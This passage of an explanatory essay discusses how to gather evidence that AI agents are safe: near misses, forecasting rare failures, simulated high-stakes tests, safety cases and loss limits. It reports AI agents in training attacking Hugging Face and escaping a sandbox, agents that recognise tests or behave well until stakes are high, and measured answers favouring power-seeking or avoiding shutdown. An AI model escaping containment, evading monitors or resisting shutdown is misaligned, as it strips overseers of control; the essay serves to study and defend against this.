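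Precursors can also show whether a safeguard would have worked. When OpenAI replayed the July attack against its new monitoring, the alert came more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is good evidence about similar attacks but weaker evidence about other kinds, because OpenAI built the new safeguards after learning from that incident.

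Near misses are probably the most useful evidence of mistakes and recklessness that a principal can easily collect. They are much less useful for detecting an agent that is waiting for a chance to do harm, because it has no reason to cause near misses while it waits.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by researchers mostly at Anthropic to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in testing. A model gives different answers to the same request, so a single harmless answer is weak evidence. The exact chance of a harmful answer, called the elicitation probability, is informative even when it is one in ten thousand.

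Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each test request, for example by sampling many answers.
2. Keep the ten highest.
3. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores will often rise in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of requests grows.
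4. Fit the line and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, it will be about 3.9 for the worst request in 100,000, a probability of about 2%. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have found nothing.

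Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of settings, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests.

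They also forecast misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

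These results are encouraging for failures that depend on chance or the wording of a request. But the evidence only covers forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the test contained, and going from 1,000 migrations to the bank's 15 million would be a factor of 15,000. A tenfold difference in the failure rate also matters a great deal near the break-even point, since 1 in 10 million is a good risk for the bank and 1 in 1 million is a bad one.

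Jones and colleagues assume that requests after release come from the same source as those in the test. An agent that behaves differently when the stakes are real breaks that assumption, and a straight line fitted to its ordinary behaviour would contain no information about how it behaves in those cases. They suggest also applying the method during use, when a developer could check the highest probabilities so far for signs that a failure is getting close.

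### Simulating the high-stakes cases

An auditor can also create the rare situations instead of waiting for them. Suppose the bank's accounts are in danger in only one migration in 10,000. For the overall risk to stay below 1 in 5 million, the agent must cause the catastrophe in fewer than 1 in 500 of those dangerous migrations. By the rule of three, the auditor needs 1,500 clean simulations of dangerous migrations instead of 15 million clean ordinary migrations. An AI agent could complete the simulations in a day or so.

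That calculation is valid only if the auditor has thought of all the dangerous situations and simulated them in realistic proportions. If half the real danger comes from a combination of events that nobody imagined, the 1,500 simulations contain no evidence about that half. Jones and colleagues note that actively searching for failures can turn up ones too rare to matter in practice, and can miss important ones if people search in the wrong place.

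The simulations also have to convince the agent that they are real. The British institute's exercises revealed differences between models that would have emerged more slowly in ordinary use, and with harm to other people, but a model could also have a low attack rate because it recognised the test. A failure in a simulation is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, and a principal should not let many passes cancel out a few failures.

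Testing the safeguards avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to escape its training environment, reach the live internet or contact agents that should be isolated. Because these models are told to break out, the test doesn't depend on catching a spontaneous attempt. However, they may not try as hard as they could.

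### Safety cases

No substitute is strong enough on its own, so developers need a way to combine them. One way is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries developed the practice. The developer has to state a claim, such as "the agent cannot destroy the accounts", and connect it to the evidence, so a reviewer can find any weak step in the argument.

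On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made a similar proposal, that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new capabilities bring behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

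Many of the guidelines address problems with this kind of evidence. Developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them, to protect later investigations. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to make that reasoning look better. A live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model, which is where most principals face the risk.

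By November, OpenAI had gone further. It reported introducing safety cases, requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and making models pass a safety review before each new stage, including deployment. It accepted that releases would be slower as a result. These commitments are substantial, but the company still decides whether its own argument is good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee may review that decision.

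Littlewood and Strigini quote a certification standard for aircraft software whose drafters looked for a way to estimate the probability of remaining errors. The drafters found none they could trust, so they left out numerical requirements and instead told developers to follow good practice and document it. Littlewood and Strigini think this falls far short of the assurance needed. A safety case for an AI model could likewise list sensible precautions without giving evidence that the risk is low enough.

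They also describe a way to keep the argument honest, which is to estimate the chance that its assumptions are false. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe over a system's lifetime at 1 in a million, provided that the monitor works and the tests were realistic. If reviewers think there is a 2% chance that one of these assumptions is false, and cautiously count every such case as a catastrophe, the total is

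(0.98 × 1/1,000,000) + (0.02 × 1) ≈ 2%.

Another million clean decisions would improve only the first term, but nearly all of the risk is in the second. Testing the monitor would reduce that risk, as would replacing the assumption with a safeguard that doesn't depend on it.

### Making the catastrophe smaller

Littlewood and Strigini's most practical suggestion is to design systems so that nobody has to rely on software being almost perfect. Under British nuclear power guidelines at the time, a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability the plant needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms. A tester can check a claim of that size, since it requires 3 ÷ (1/10,000) = 30,000 demands without failure.

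For the bank, the equivalent is a backup on a system that the agent has no means of reaching. If this reduces the worst possible loss from $1 billion to $1 million, the number of clean migrations needed falls from 15 million to

3 × $1,000,000 ÷ $200 = 15,000.

Even if the backup costs $50 per migration and reduces the gain to $150, the clean record needs to be only 20,000 migrations long. The formula assumes the same risk at every decision, so a clean record of that length is still no evidence against an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high. But the limit on the loss doesn't depend on the agent's motives, so if the limit holds, even such an agent can cost the bank no more than $1 million per catastrophe.

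OpenAI made a comparable change after the Hugging Face attack, when it cut its frontier training systems off from the live internet. Its agents had already escaped from one sandbox, so it doesn't consider this sufficient, and it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.
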